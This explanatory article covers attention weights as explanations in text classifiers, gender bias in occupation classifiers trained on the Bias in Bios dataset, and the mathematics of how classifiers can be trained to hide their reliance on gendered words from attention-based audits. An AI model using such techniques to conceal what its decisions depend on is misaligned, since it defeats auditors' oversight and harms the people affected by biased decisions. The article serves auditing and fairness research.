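# Text classifiers trained to hide their use of gendered words from attention-based explanations

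## What attention weights are and why they are read as explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that guess a person's occupation from a short biography. Many text classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a number between 0 and 1 called its attention weight. Developers often display the weights by highlighting the words, with darker shades for larger weights, and people then take the darkly highlighted words to be the reasons for the label.

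Reading attention weights as explanations matters most where a decision should not depend on certain words. An employer who sorts applications with a classifier may want to show that it ignores "she" and "Mr." by pointing to the low attention weights on those words, but this is weak evidence. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers trained to put almost no attention weight on gendered words while their predictions still depended on them.

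### From words to a prediction

A neural network works on numbers, so a classifier first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The network learns these vectors, called embeddings, during training. Some classifiers then pass the embeddings through further layers that adjust each vector according to the words around it. With or without these layers, the classifier has one vector $h_t$ for each position $t$ in the text.

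The last step of the classifier takes a single vector, however long the text is, and the attention mechanism produces it. It first computes a score for each position. In the simplest version the score is the dot product of $h_t$ with a query vector $q$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products:

$$u_t = q \cdot h_t$$

A function called the softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

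$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. A weight is therefore a share: if one word's weight goes up, the weights of other words must come down. The mechanism multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, and the classifier computes its prediction from the sum $c$:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc + b)$$

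Here $W$ and $b$ are also learned during training, and the second softmax gives one probability for each label. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built an occupation classifier this way, adding a small layer before the dot product.

The query vector is easy to interpret in human terms. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) compares it to a fixed question, "what is the informative word". Its values start out random, however, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network only to make the correct label more probable. The informative words aren't marked in training, and the training objective doesn't reward weights for accurately showing what the prediction depends on.

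A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The text is "She performs surgery", and the possible labels are surgeon and physician. Each vector has two entries, and the query vector is (1, 0), so each word's score is the first entry of its vector.

| Word | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | (1, −2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| performs | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
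| surgery | (2, 2) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The weighted sum of the vectors is (1.58, 0.84). In this example, the prediction uses only the second entry, and positive values favour surgeon. With two labels, the final softmax reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−0.84)), which gives a probability of 0.70 for surgeon.

### Attention and reliance

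If "he" replaces "she" and has the vector (1, 2), the score is still 1, so all three attention weights are unchanged and the highlighting on the two sentences would look the same. However, the probability of surgeon rises from 0.70 to 0.86.

A prediction relies on a token if removing or replacing the token would change the prediction or its probability. Reliance therefore depends on how the model's output differs between versions of a text. An attention weight comes from one run on one version, and it is the number that multiplies one vector in a sum. In the example, the weight of 0.24 on "she" does not show which of the two labels the word favours.

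Pruthi and colleagues use the term "impermissible tokens" for a predefined list of words that a decision should not depend on. For gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues drew up a list that has become a model for later work: the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". The list covers only explicit markers and does not include "husband".

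### Three kinds of classifier

Most of the evidence comes from three designs, which differ in what happens to the vectors before the attention mechanism weights them.

The simplest design applies attention directly to the embeddings, as in the example above. The vector for "she" then holds information only about "she", and the weighted sum is the first step that combines information from different words.

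A BiLSTM classifier places a recurrent network between the embeddings and the attention mechanism. A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a vector, its hidden state, at each word, using that word's embedding and the previous state. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common type with extra controls over what the state keeps. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, makes one pass from left to right and one from right to left, then joins the two states at each word. In "She performs surgery", the vector at "performs" can therefore hold information about both "She" and "surgery". *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced attention for translation, used a bidirectional recurrent network so that each word's vector would summarise the words before and after it, especially those close by.

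BERT goes much further in the same direction. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained this network at Google on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the tokens and having the network predict them. A developer then trains it a little more on labelled texts to obtain a classifier. BERT has no recurrent network. It relies on self-attention, in which every position in the text has a query of its own and computes attention weights over all positions, to the left and to the right. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

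$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by a constant that depends on the length $d_k$ of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights, and the position's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. Each such calculation is called a head. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads running in parallel. Each layer takes the previous layer's vectors as input, so from the second layer on, the heads work on vectors that already mix information from different tokens.

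For classification, BERT adds an artificial token, [CLS], to the front of every text. Its vector picks up information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the classifier predicts the label from the vector's final state. BERT's attention to "she" usually means the weight that [CLS] gives to "she", but each of the 144 heads computes this weight separately. If one head in a layer puts nearly all its weight on "she" and the other eleven put none there, the layer's average is about 0.08 and its maximum is close to 1, so an auditor has to choose which to look at.

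BERT is old by the field's standards, but networks of its type are still used. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts them first among the model families for quick, bounded decisions, where a specialised model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds and a large language model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds.

In both the BiLSTM and BERT, the colour shown on a word represents the attention weight on a vector computed from that word and the words around it. Pruthi and colleagues remark that practitioners often overlook this.

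### How highlighting became a form of explanation

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention because earlier translation networks compressed each sentence into a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. The attention weights could also be drawn as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and the grids made sense. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weights fell on "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European". Bahdanau and colleagues took the grids to show which source words were more important for each translated word. A bilingual reader can compare such a grid with the known matches between English and French words, but there are no known matches between a classifier's label and the individual words of its input.

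Yang and colleagues carried the practice over to classification. Learned weights improved accuracy a little (68.2% against 67.0% for plain averaging on one set of Yelp reviews), and they said attention also gives "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Their highlighted reviews show heavy weights on "delicious" and "amazing". They also found that the weights on "good" cluster near zero in one-star reviews and increase with the rating. This pattern suggests that weights track importance, but nobody had altered a review to test whether the predictions followed the weights.

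In a study of gender bias, De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote that "the attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive." They illustrated this with a biography of Bill Gates that their network labelled "software engineer", in which "software" and "architect" have the strongest colour.

Attention weights are appealing as explanations partly because the network already computes them. Each word has one weight, and because the weights add up to 1, they look like shares of the credit. Kadem and Zheng add that attention maps resembled the way people read, whereas the hidden states of a recurrent network resembled nothing at all. Reading the weights this way assumes that the words with high weights are responsible for the output, as Jain and Wallace (2019) pointed out in *Attention is not Explanation*. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption, and they admitted that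 one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability.

Attention weights are still read as explanations, despite criticism of the practice. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) says that attention weights make it possible to trace a decision back to parts of the input, and that displaying them makes biases easier to diagnose. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) is more careful. It reviews the dispute and maintains that attention scores over the sentences of a legal case offer some useful explanation. It then deletes the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the predictions change, which tests whether the model relies on those sentences in a way that the scores alone could not.

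### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's prediction depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes describes how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

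Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's approval of an explanation cannot show that it is faithful to the model, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

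A recent study of job advertisements shows how easily the two are confused. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that matches sentences in job advertisements to skills and uses its attention weights to explain each match. As a check, two annotators from the team marked the words that justified a given skill in 50 sentences. The weights correlated with their marks at 0.56 and 0.50, not far below the 0.60 between the annotators. This supports the paper's description of the explanations as "intuitively plausible to human experts", but no one deleted a highlighted word to see whether the match still held.

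Some researchers deliberately favor plausibility over faithfulness. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a system to produce the highlights people would choose, partly because tests of faithfulness have faults. Deleting words creates texts unlike those in the training data, and a network may compensate for a missing word in other ways. These faults are real, but plausibility is still a bad standard for an audit. Most people expect "surgery" to matter in a surgeon's biography and will accept a highlight on it, whether or not "she" also affected the classification.

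Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models and tasks, than collect counterexamples. They treat highlighting as a claim about which parts of a text were more relevant to the decision, and such a claim can be checked.

Suppose an auditor who has skipped the check is reviewing an occupation classifier. In a biography with the label "physician", the auditor sees strong colour on "medicine" and none on "she", and concludes that gender played no part. Pruthi and colleagues use nearly the same example, a "Ms. X" who practises medicine in Memphis. The auditor's conclusion rests on two inferences. The first is that the prediction does not rely on "she", because the weight on that word is small. This may be false if, for instance, the vectors of neighbouring words hold the same information. The second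 is that the prediction does not depend on gender at all. This may be false even if the first inference is sound, because the classifier may rely on a proxy, a permitted word such as "husband" that carries information about gender.

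## Measurements of gender bias in an occupation classifier

An auditor can test both of these inferences by measuring how the classifier behaves. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for occupation classifiers by comparing how often the classifiers were right about men and about women, and by swapping gendered words to see which predictions changed. They also drew conclusions from one classifier's attention weights, but those conclusions are harder to defend.

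### The biographies and the classifiers

The dataset, Bias in Bios, contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 28 common occupations. They took the label from the first sentence and then removed that sentence, so a classifier has to work out the occupation from the rest, typically about 70 tokens. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406.

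Each person's gender came from the pronouns, so the data cover only men and women, a simplification that De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) found errors in the automatic labels and advised against reading too much into small differences on this dataset. Some categories also overlap. A surgeon is also a physician, for example, and the label depends on which word the first sentence uses. Pruthi and colleagues later took the physicians and surgeons for their experiment from this dataset.

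De-Arteaga and colleagues built three kinds of classifier. The bag-of-words classifier records only which words occur in a biography. The averaging classifier takes the mean of the words' pre-trained embeddings. The recurrent network reads the biography in both directions and is the only one with an attention mechanism. They trained each kind once on complete biographies and once on biographies without first names and the other impermissible tokens. The classifiers trained without these tokens, called anonymised baselines, were about as accurate as those trained on complete biographies.

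### The gap in true positive rates

The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier labels correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated it separately for women and men and took the difference. With $Y$ for the true occupation and $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one, the gap for occupation $y$ is:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{woman}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{man}, Y=y)$$

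The bag-of-words classifier trained on complete biographies labelled 71% of male surgeons correctly but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Such a gap makes an existing imbalance worse. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and their share of the surgeons whom the classifier labels correctly is smaller:

$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

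A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would therefore find a group that is 11.6% women. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the further their true positive rate tends to fall below men's, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated a process in which the people labelled correctly in one round become the candidates for the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking over ten rounds.

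The gap shows that a classifier works less well for one group, but not why. The classifier may rely on "she" or on a proxy for gender. It may also respond to a real difference in the work, since De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different things. A gap of zero doesn't show that a classifier ignores gender, either. Webster and colleagues note that a model could be equally accurate for both groups because it has learned that biographies describe men and women differently.

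Researchers still use the gap to evaluate large language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) adopts it as the main fairness measure for models trained on synthetic text. However, a single figure for all occupations can mislead. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1 has an overall gap of only 6.05 points, but the root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations is 28.5 points. The root mean square gives extra weight to large gaps, and gaps in favour of women do not cancel gaps in favour of men. The test used a reduced version of the dataset, so chance variation in rare occupations may account for some of the 28.5 points.

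*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses a similar-looking measure that captures something different. It compares the whole distribution of occupations predicted for men with the distribution predicted for women, using 30,000 of the biographies and 16 open language models. The distance between the distributions is 28.3% for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which labels 47.1% of the biographies correctly. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would score above zero, because the mix of occupations in the dataset differs between men and women.

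### The swap test

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the effect of gendered words directly with a swap test, in which the auditor replaces only the gendered words with their counterparts and checks whether the prediction changes. They swapped the pronouns and titles in the test biographies and deleted the first names. Economists had earlier run a similar experiment, answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varying only the names. The table gives the results for classifiers trained on complete biographies, along with the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each occupation.

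| Classifier | Predictions that changed in the swap test | Correlation, trained on complete biographies | Correlation, anonymised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

For the network with attention, 4.6% is about 4,600 of the 99,335 test biographies. Many of the changes also match stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier labelled some female rappers and male paralegals correctly only after the swap. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of those rappers "models" and 7.1% of those paralegals "attorneys".

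These changes are direct evidence that the predictions rely on explicit gender markers. Neither the gap nor an attention weight can provide such evidence. The percentages are less reliable as a measure of how much the predictions rely on those markers. The swapped versions also lack first names, so removing the name may have changed some predictions. In addition, the test counts a biography only if its label changes. In the earlier example of "She performs surgery", the swap made surgeon more probable but did not change the label, so this test would not have counted it.

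Some predictions change after any edit, even one unrelated to gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a language model's answers changed. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, 14.1% changed, and the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not have such a comparison for their percentages.

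Yang and colleagues then made the comparison on professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, using two sizes of the language model Qwen3. On the larger of their two samples, the swap changed the label more often than a paraphrase of similar size did, but only by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. Few labels changed because most biographies were far from the boundary between the two occupations. An auditor who compared only labels would therefore see almost no bias, so an auditor with access to the model's scores should compare those too.

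Swapping pronouns and titles cannot detect a proxy, because the proxy is the same in both versions of the text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) showed this in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* with a bag-of-words classifier trained on the biographies. They set its coefficients for gendered words to zero, so swapping those words could not change any prediction and the swap test would find no bias. Most occupations still had a gap in true positive rates.

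Chen and colleagues also trained BERT and a related network, ALBERT, on the biographies and measured how much the true positive rate changed when the same biographies had female rather than male words. In nearly every occupation, this difference was closer to zero than the ordinary gap between women and men. In a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, one measure showed a disadvantage for women and the other a disadvantage for men.

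Reducing one kind of bias may leave another in place. Webster and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia text together with gender-swapped copies of its sentences. In a test of sentence similarity, the correlation between the model's gender preferences and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.56 to 0.06. On Bias in Bios, the slope of the gender gap against the share of women changed little, from 0.29 to 0.32. The biographies used to train the occupation classifier still contained names and pronouns, which may have let it relearn the association.

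### What De-Arteaga and colleagues read from attention

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for proxies using attention weights, which they took to indicate the most predictive tokens. They first trained a separate network to predict gender from biographies with the impermissible tokens removed. They then added up each word's attention weight across the test biographies. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals.

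When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the gendered words from the biographies, the occupation classifier put more attention weight on "women" in every occupation. The weights on "wife" and "husband" also rose, but by less. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifier uses proxies when explicit gender markers are missing.

They may well be right, but the attention weights are weak evidence. Adding up weights favours common words, which collect more weight because they occur more often. The weights are also hard to compare between the two versions of the classifier, because the weights in each text add up to 1. Deleting "she" and "her" therefore raises the weights on the remaining words even if the classifier treats those words exactly as before. If the deleted words had held 10% of the weight, every other weight would rise by about 11%. A larger rise would need another explanation,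 but not necessarily gender, since "women" may appear in a description of someone's medical practice and help identify the job.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also observed non-zero attention weights on "women" in occupations with little or no gap, and inferred that a classifier can use gender without producing a gap. That is possible, but the softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so a non-zero weight is not evidence that the classifier uses the word. A direct test would delete "women" from the biographies and record which predictions change. Without such a test, the attention weights are only a reasonable guide to which words the classifier might use.

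In the paper's appendix, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the occupation classifier that they had trained without gendered words and ran it on biographies that contained them. This classifier put much more attention weight on "she" than the classifier trained on complete biographies did, even though "she" had never appeared in its training texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the pre-trained embeddings, which carry information about "she" from other texts. Plausibly, the classifier gave "she" a high weight because the word's embedding resembles those of words such as "women", for which it had learned high scores.

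The classifier trained on texts containing "she" gave the word less attention weight than the classifier trained without it. This counts against treating attention weights as a record of what a classifier has learned to use. It is unknown whether the extra weight affected the second classifier's predictions, because the swap-test figures are for classifiers trained on complete biographies. An employer who deletes gendered words from the training texts should also delete them from the applications that the classifier later processes.

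### Why deleting gendered words does not remove gender

Even thorough deletion of gendered words leaves much information about gender in the text. In the 2019 study, deletion reduced the gaps in true positive rates, but some remained very large, and the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each occupation. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024), an occupation classifier trained on biographies without gender indications still had a gap of 11.22 points. Keeping the gendered words and adding artificial biographies with the opposite gender reduced the gap further than deletion did, with no loss of accuracy.

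De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much information about gender remains in the anonymised biographies by training classifiers to predict gender from them. They took equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that knowing the occupation would not help and guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it infeasible to delete every word that correlates with gender, because so many do to some degree.

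*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher figure for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with improved training. RoBERTa predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the original biographies, and with 90% accuracy after the researchers replaced first names with "Sam" and neutralised other gendered words. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 68.2%, because the researchers did not balance the sample, and occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. They also used a list to remove names, so any first name missing from it would have stayed in the text. Still, 90% is far above 62%, and much of the difference probably comes from proxies.

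Recommendation letters also contain proxies for gender, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical training programme in the United States. They replaced male words with female ones throughout, including family terms and words like "fraternity". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then predicted the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, down from 99.9%. Answering "male" every time would have scored higher, because 69% of the letters were about men, although Alexander and colleagues call 63% well above chance. The classifier was right for 74% of the men's letters and 40% of the women's. Averaging the two groups, which is a fairer measure, gives 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

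Alexander and colleagues then masked the words that seemed most indicative of gender, such as "humanitarian" and "delightful" for women and "military" and "combat" for men. DistilBERT's average barely changed, falling to 56% at the lowest. The larger model, Llama 2, appeared to lose all ability to detect gender, but its scores after the masking are almost exactly those of a classifier that labels every letter "male". Its training may have failed, in which case the result does not show that the masking removed the remaining information.

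Some proxies are words that a list of gendered words would probably miss. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles. They paired every profile with 40 names, so the men's and women's résumés came from identical profiles, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier based on word frequencies still recovered the gender of the name in 67% to 88% of cases, depending on which of three models had written the résumé, compared with 50% for guessing. The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. People may not write their own résumés this way, so the percentages apply only to résumés that language models write.

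Gender may be predictable from a text without affecting a decision. Leininger and colleagues describe recoverable gender as a precondition for bias, not evidence of discrimination. To show that a proxy affects a decision, an auditor has to change the proxy and see whether the decision changes. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, altering details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering in 100 neutral résumés to produce 4,000 variants. The language models that screened the résumés could infer gender from hobbies and activities, and they favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men. The résumés were anonymous, so swapping names and pronouns would not have revealed this.

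## Mathematical reasons why a small attention weight can go with a large influence

A swap test can show that a classifier relies on "she" even when the attention weight on "she" is close to zero. This is possible because a word's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight, and because the word's information can also reach the prediction through the vectors of other words. Different sets of weights can also sometimes produce exactly the same output, though this matters less for deception than it may seem.

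### The size of a word's vector

The output layer of the classifier introduced at the start is linear, so applying it to each vector $h_t$ before taking the weighted sum $c$ gives the same answer as applying it afterwards. Suppose the labels are surgeon and physician, and let $w$ be the output layer's row for surgeon minus its row for physician. Leaving aside a constant, the number that decides the label is:

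$$z = w \cdot c = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(w \cdot h_t)$$

The probability of surgeon is $1/(1+\exp(-z))$. A word's label score, $w \cdot h_t$, is positive if the word favours surgeon and negative if it favours physician. It differs from the attention score, $q \cdot h_t$, which determines the word's weight. Each word contributes its weight times its label score to $z$, so a word with a small weight can still make a large contribution if its label score is large enough.

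The table compares two classifiers with invented numbers. Both have the simplest design, with attention applied directly to the embeddings.

| | Weight on "she" | Label score of "she" | Weight on other words | Label score of other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.50 | −4 | 0.50 | +1 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |
| Classifier B | 0.01 | −200 | 0.99 | about +0.505 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 |

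Both classifiers give surgeon a probability of 0.18. If "he" has the same attention score as "she" and the opposite label score, replacing "she" with "he" raises the total to +2.5 and the probability to 0.92 in both. Deleting "she" also changes the label in both, because the other words then share all the weight. The probability of surgeon rises to 0.73 in classifier A and 0.62 in classifier B. In the highlighted text, however, "she" would be dark in classifier A and almost colourless in classifier B.

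Getting from A to B takes two changes to the vector for "she". Its attention score has to fall by about 4.6 relative to the other words, which reduces its weight from 0.50 to 0.01 because the softmax uses exponentials. Its label score has to become 50 times larger. The two changes can be made independently, since the query and the output layer can respond to different entries of the vector. However, the label score has to grow by the same factor as the weight shrinks. At a weight of 0.0001, "she" would need a label score of −20,000 to make the same contribution, and at a weight of exactly zero, no label score would be large enough.

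### Measures that include the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a BERT attention head as the same kind of sum:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the head at position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that vector after the head transforms it. They proposed measuring a token's contribution to the output by $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$, the attention weight times the length, or norm, of the transformed vector. This measure is called norm-weighted attention. If all the vectors in classifiers A and B point along $w$, and $w$ has length 1, norm-weighted attention is 2 for "she" and 0.5 for the other words together in both classifiers. It therefore shows the influence of "she" even when the word's attention weight is only 0.01.

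Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the transformed vectors typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. In the head with the largest relative spread, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of about 13. This is well below the factor of 50 in the invented example, but nobody had trained this network to hide anything. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the embeddings of impermissible tokens grew when training reduced the attention on them.

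In ordinary BERT, the usual mismatch is a large attention weight with a small contribution. BERT adds a token called [SEP] at the end of each passage, and many attention heads give it a large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors for [SEP] tend to be short where the weights are large (a correlation of −0.69), so the token adds little to the output. They also found that rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. Pronouns are common, so their attention weights in ordinary BERT probably overstate their contribution more often than they understate it.

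Length alone can also mislead, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when added. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore included direction. With $v_j$ for the transformed vector and $o$ for the output of the attention layer, a token's contribution weight is:

$$c_j = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles, and negative if it points away from the output. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of a text received 70.8% of the attention on average but made only 14.2% of the contribution. For the remaining tokens, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions. Adding the vectors' lengths raised this to 58%, and adding their directions instead raised it to 83%.

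Cunningham and Muça Cirone then removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest, except those that attract attention but carry little meaning. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights damaged the models' predictions most, and removing those with the highest attention weights damaged them least. This is good evidence that the vector matters in large language models. However, the contribution weight compares a vector with the whole output of one attention layer, and the direction that separates surgeon from physician may be only a small part of that output. An auditor of a classifier with a single attention step can do better by calculating the label scores.

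Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed such a classifier mathematically. For one head, they showed that the output $f$ responds to a small change in a word's embedding $e_t$ as follows:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q$$

In this formula, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, and $d$ is the length of the query. The first term is the change in what the word itself adds to the sum. The second term arises because changing a word also changes its attention score, which changes the weights of all the words. Both terms include the output layer, which is not part of the attention weights. For example, if the output layer turns a word's value vector into zero, the word adds nothing to the output, however large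 its weight.

### Information from one word in another word's vector

A word with a small attention weight can have a large influence, even without a large vector, if the classifier mixes information between words before it applies attention. When a BiLSTM reads "She practices medicine", its vector at "practices" can also hold information about "She". Attention to "practices" then passes that information to the prediction, but only "practices" is strongly highlighted.

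A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose each vector is a blend of the embeddings $x_s$ of all the words, where $m_{ts}$ is the share of word $s$ in the vector at position $t$. The weighted sum is then:

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t \sum_s m_{ts}\, x_s = \sum_s \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, m_{ts}\Big) x_s$$

The expression in brackets is the total share of word $s$ in the sum. Say the vector at "practices" is 40% "she", the vector at "medicine" is 10% "she", and the vector at "she" is all "she". If the attention weights are 0.01 on "she", 0.69 on "practices" and 0.30 on "medicine", the total share of "she" is:

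$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.69 \times 0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.10 \approx 0.32$$

The share is 32 times the attention weight. It would still be about 0.31 if the weight on "she" were zero, so mixing can let a word influence the output with no attention on it at all, which a large vector cannot do. Real networks are not linear, and their shares vary from text to text, but mixing can hide a word's influence in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues found strong mixing of this kind in a BiLSTM.

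BERT has many indirect routes from a word to [CLS]. In one layer, the position of "practices" might give "she" a weight of 0.5, and in the next layer [CLS] might give that position a weight of 0.6. Ignoring the other transformations in each layer, [CLS] then receives information from "she" with a combined weight of 0.30. An auditor who checked only the weight that [CLS] gives to "she", even in all 144 heads, would miss this path.

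Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated the amount of mixing in BERT by measuring how sensitive each vector is to small changes in each input token. At the median, a position's own token accounted for 30.6% of the sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Most of the mixing was local, the nearest neighbours contributed most, and in biographies "she" often stands next to a verb. These percentages measure sensitivity in general, so they don't show how much information about gender moves from one word to another.

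A word's vector can contain a lot of information about its context and still be identifiable as that word's. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation to match the vectors from BERT's last layer to the words at the same positions, and it picked the right word 93% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to call one of these vectors "the vector for 'practices'", although it may also hold information about other words.

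### Different weights with the same output

Even if the vectors stay fixed, the output of an attention head may not reveal which weights produced it. Suppose someone changes each weight $\alpha_t$ by an amount $\delta_t$. The output $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$ stays exactly the same if:

$$\sum_t \delta_t\, v_t = 0$$

The null space is the set of all changes that satisfy this equation. If it contains a nonzero change, the weights are not identifiable, meaning the output does not determine them uniquely.

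A head's attention weights can change without affecting its output if there are more tokens than equations the weights must satisfy. Each head in the smaller version of BERT uses value vectors with 64 entries, so keeping the output the same gives 64 equations, with one unknown for each token. The weights must also add up to 1, which makes 65 equations. A typical biography in Bias in Bios has about 70 tokens, or 72 with [CLS] and [SEP], which leaves at least 7 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

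The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive, as Brunner and colleagues point out. The step may have to be tiny if it lowers a weight that is already close to zero. The proof therefore shows that other weights exist, but not that they would look different to someone reading the highlights.

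A newer proof suggests that the problem is worse for long texts. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, show that different sets of attention weights over $N$ tokens can produce the same output if the value vectors have fewer than $N - 1$ entries. A text of a million tokens would need value vectors with about a million entries to give every set of weights a different output. They use this to argue that language models should attend to only a few tokens at a time. It also means that many different highlightings of a long document are compatible with one output.

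If only the prediction has to stay the same, the attention weights can change even in short texts. In a classifier with one attention step and two labels, the prediction depends only on the number $z$. Keeping $z$ fixed and the sum of the weights at 1 imposes two equations, so the weights of a 72-token text can change in at least 70 independent directions, and three tokens are enough for one such direction.

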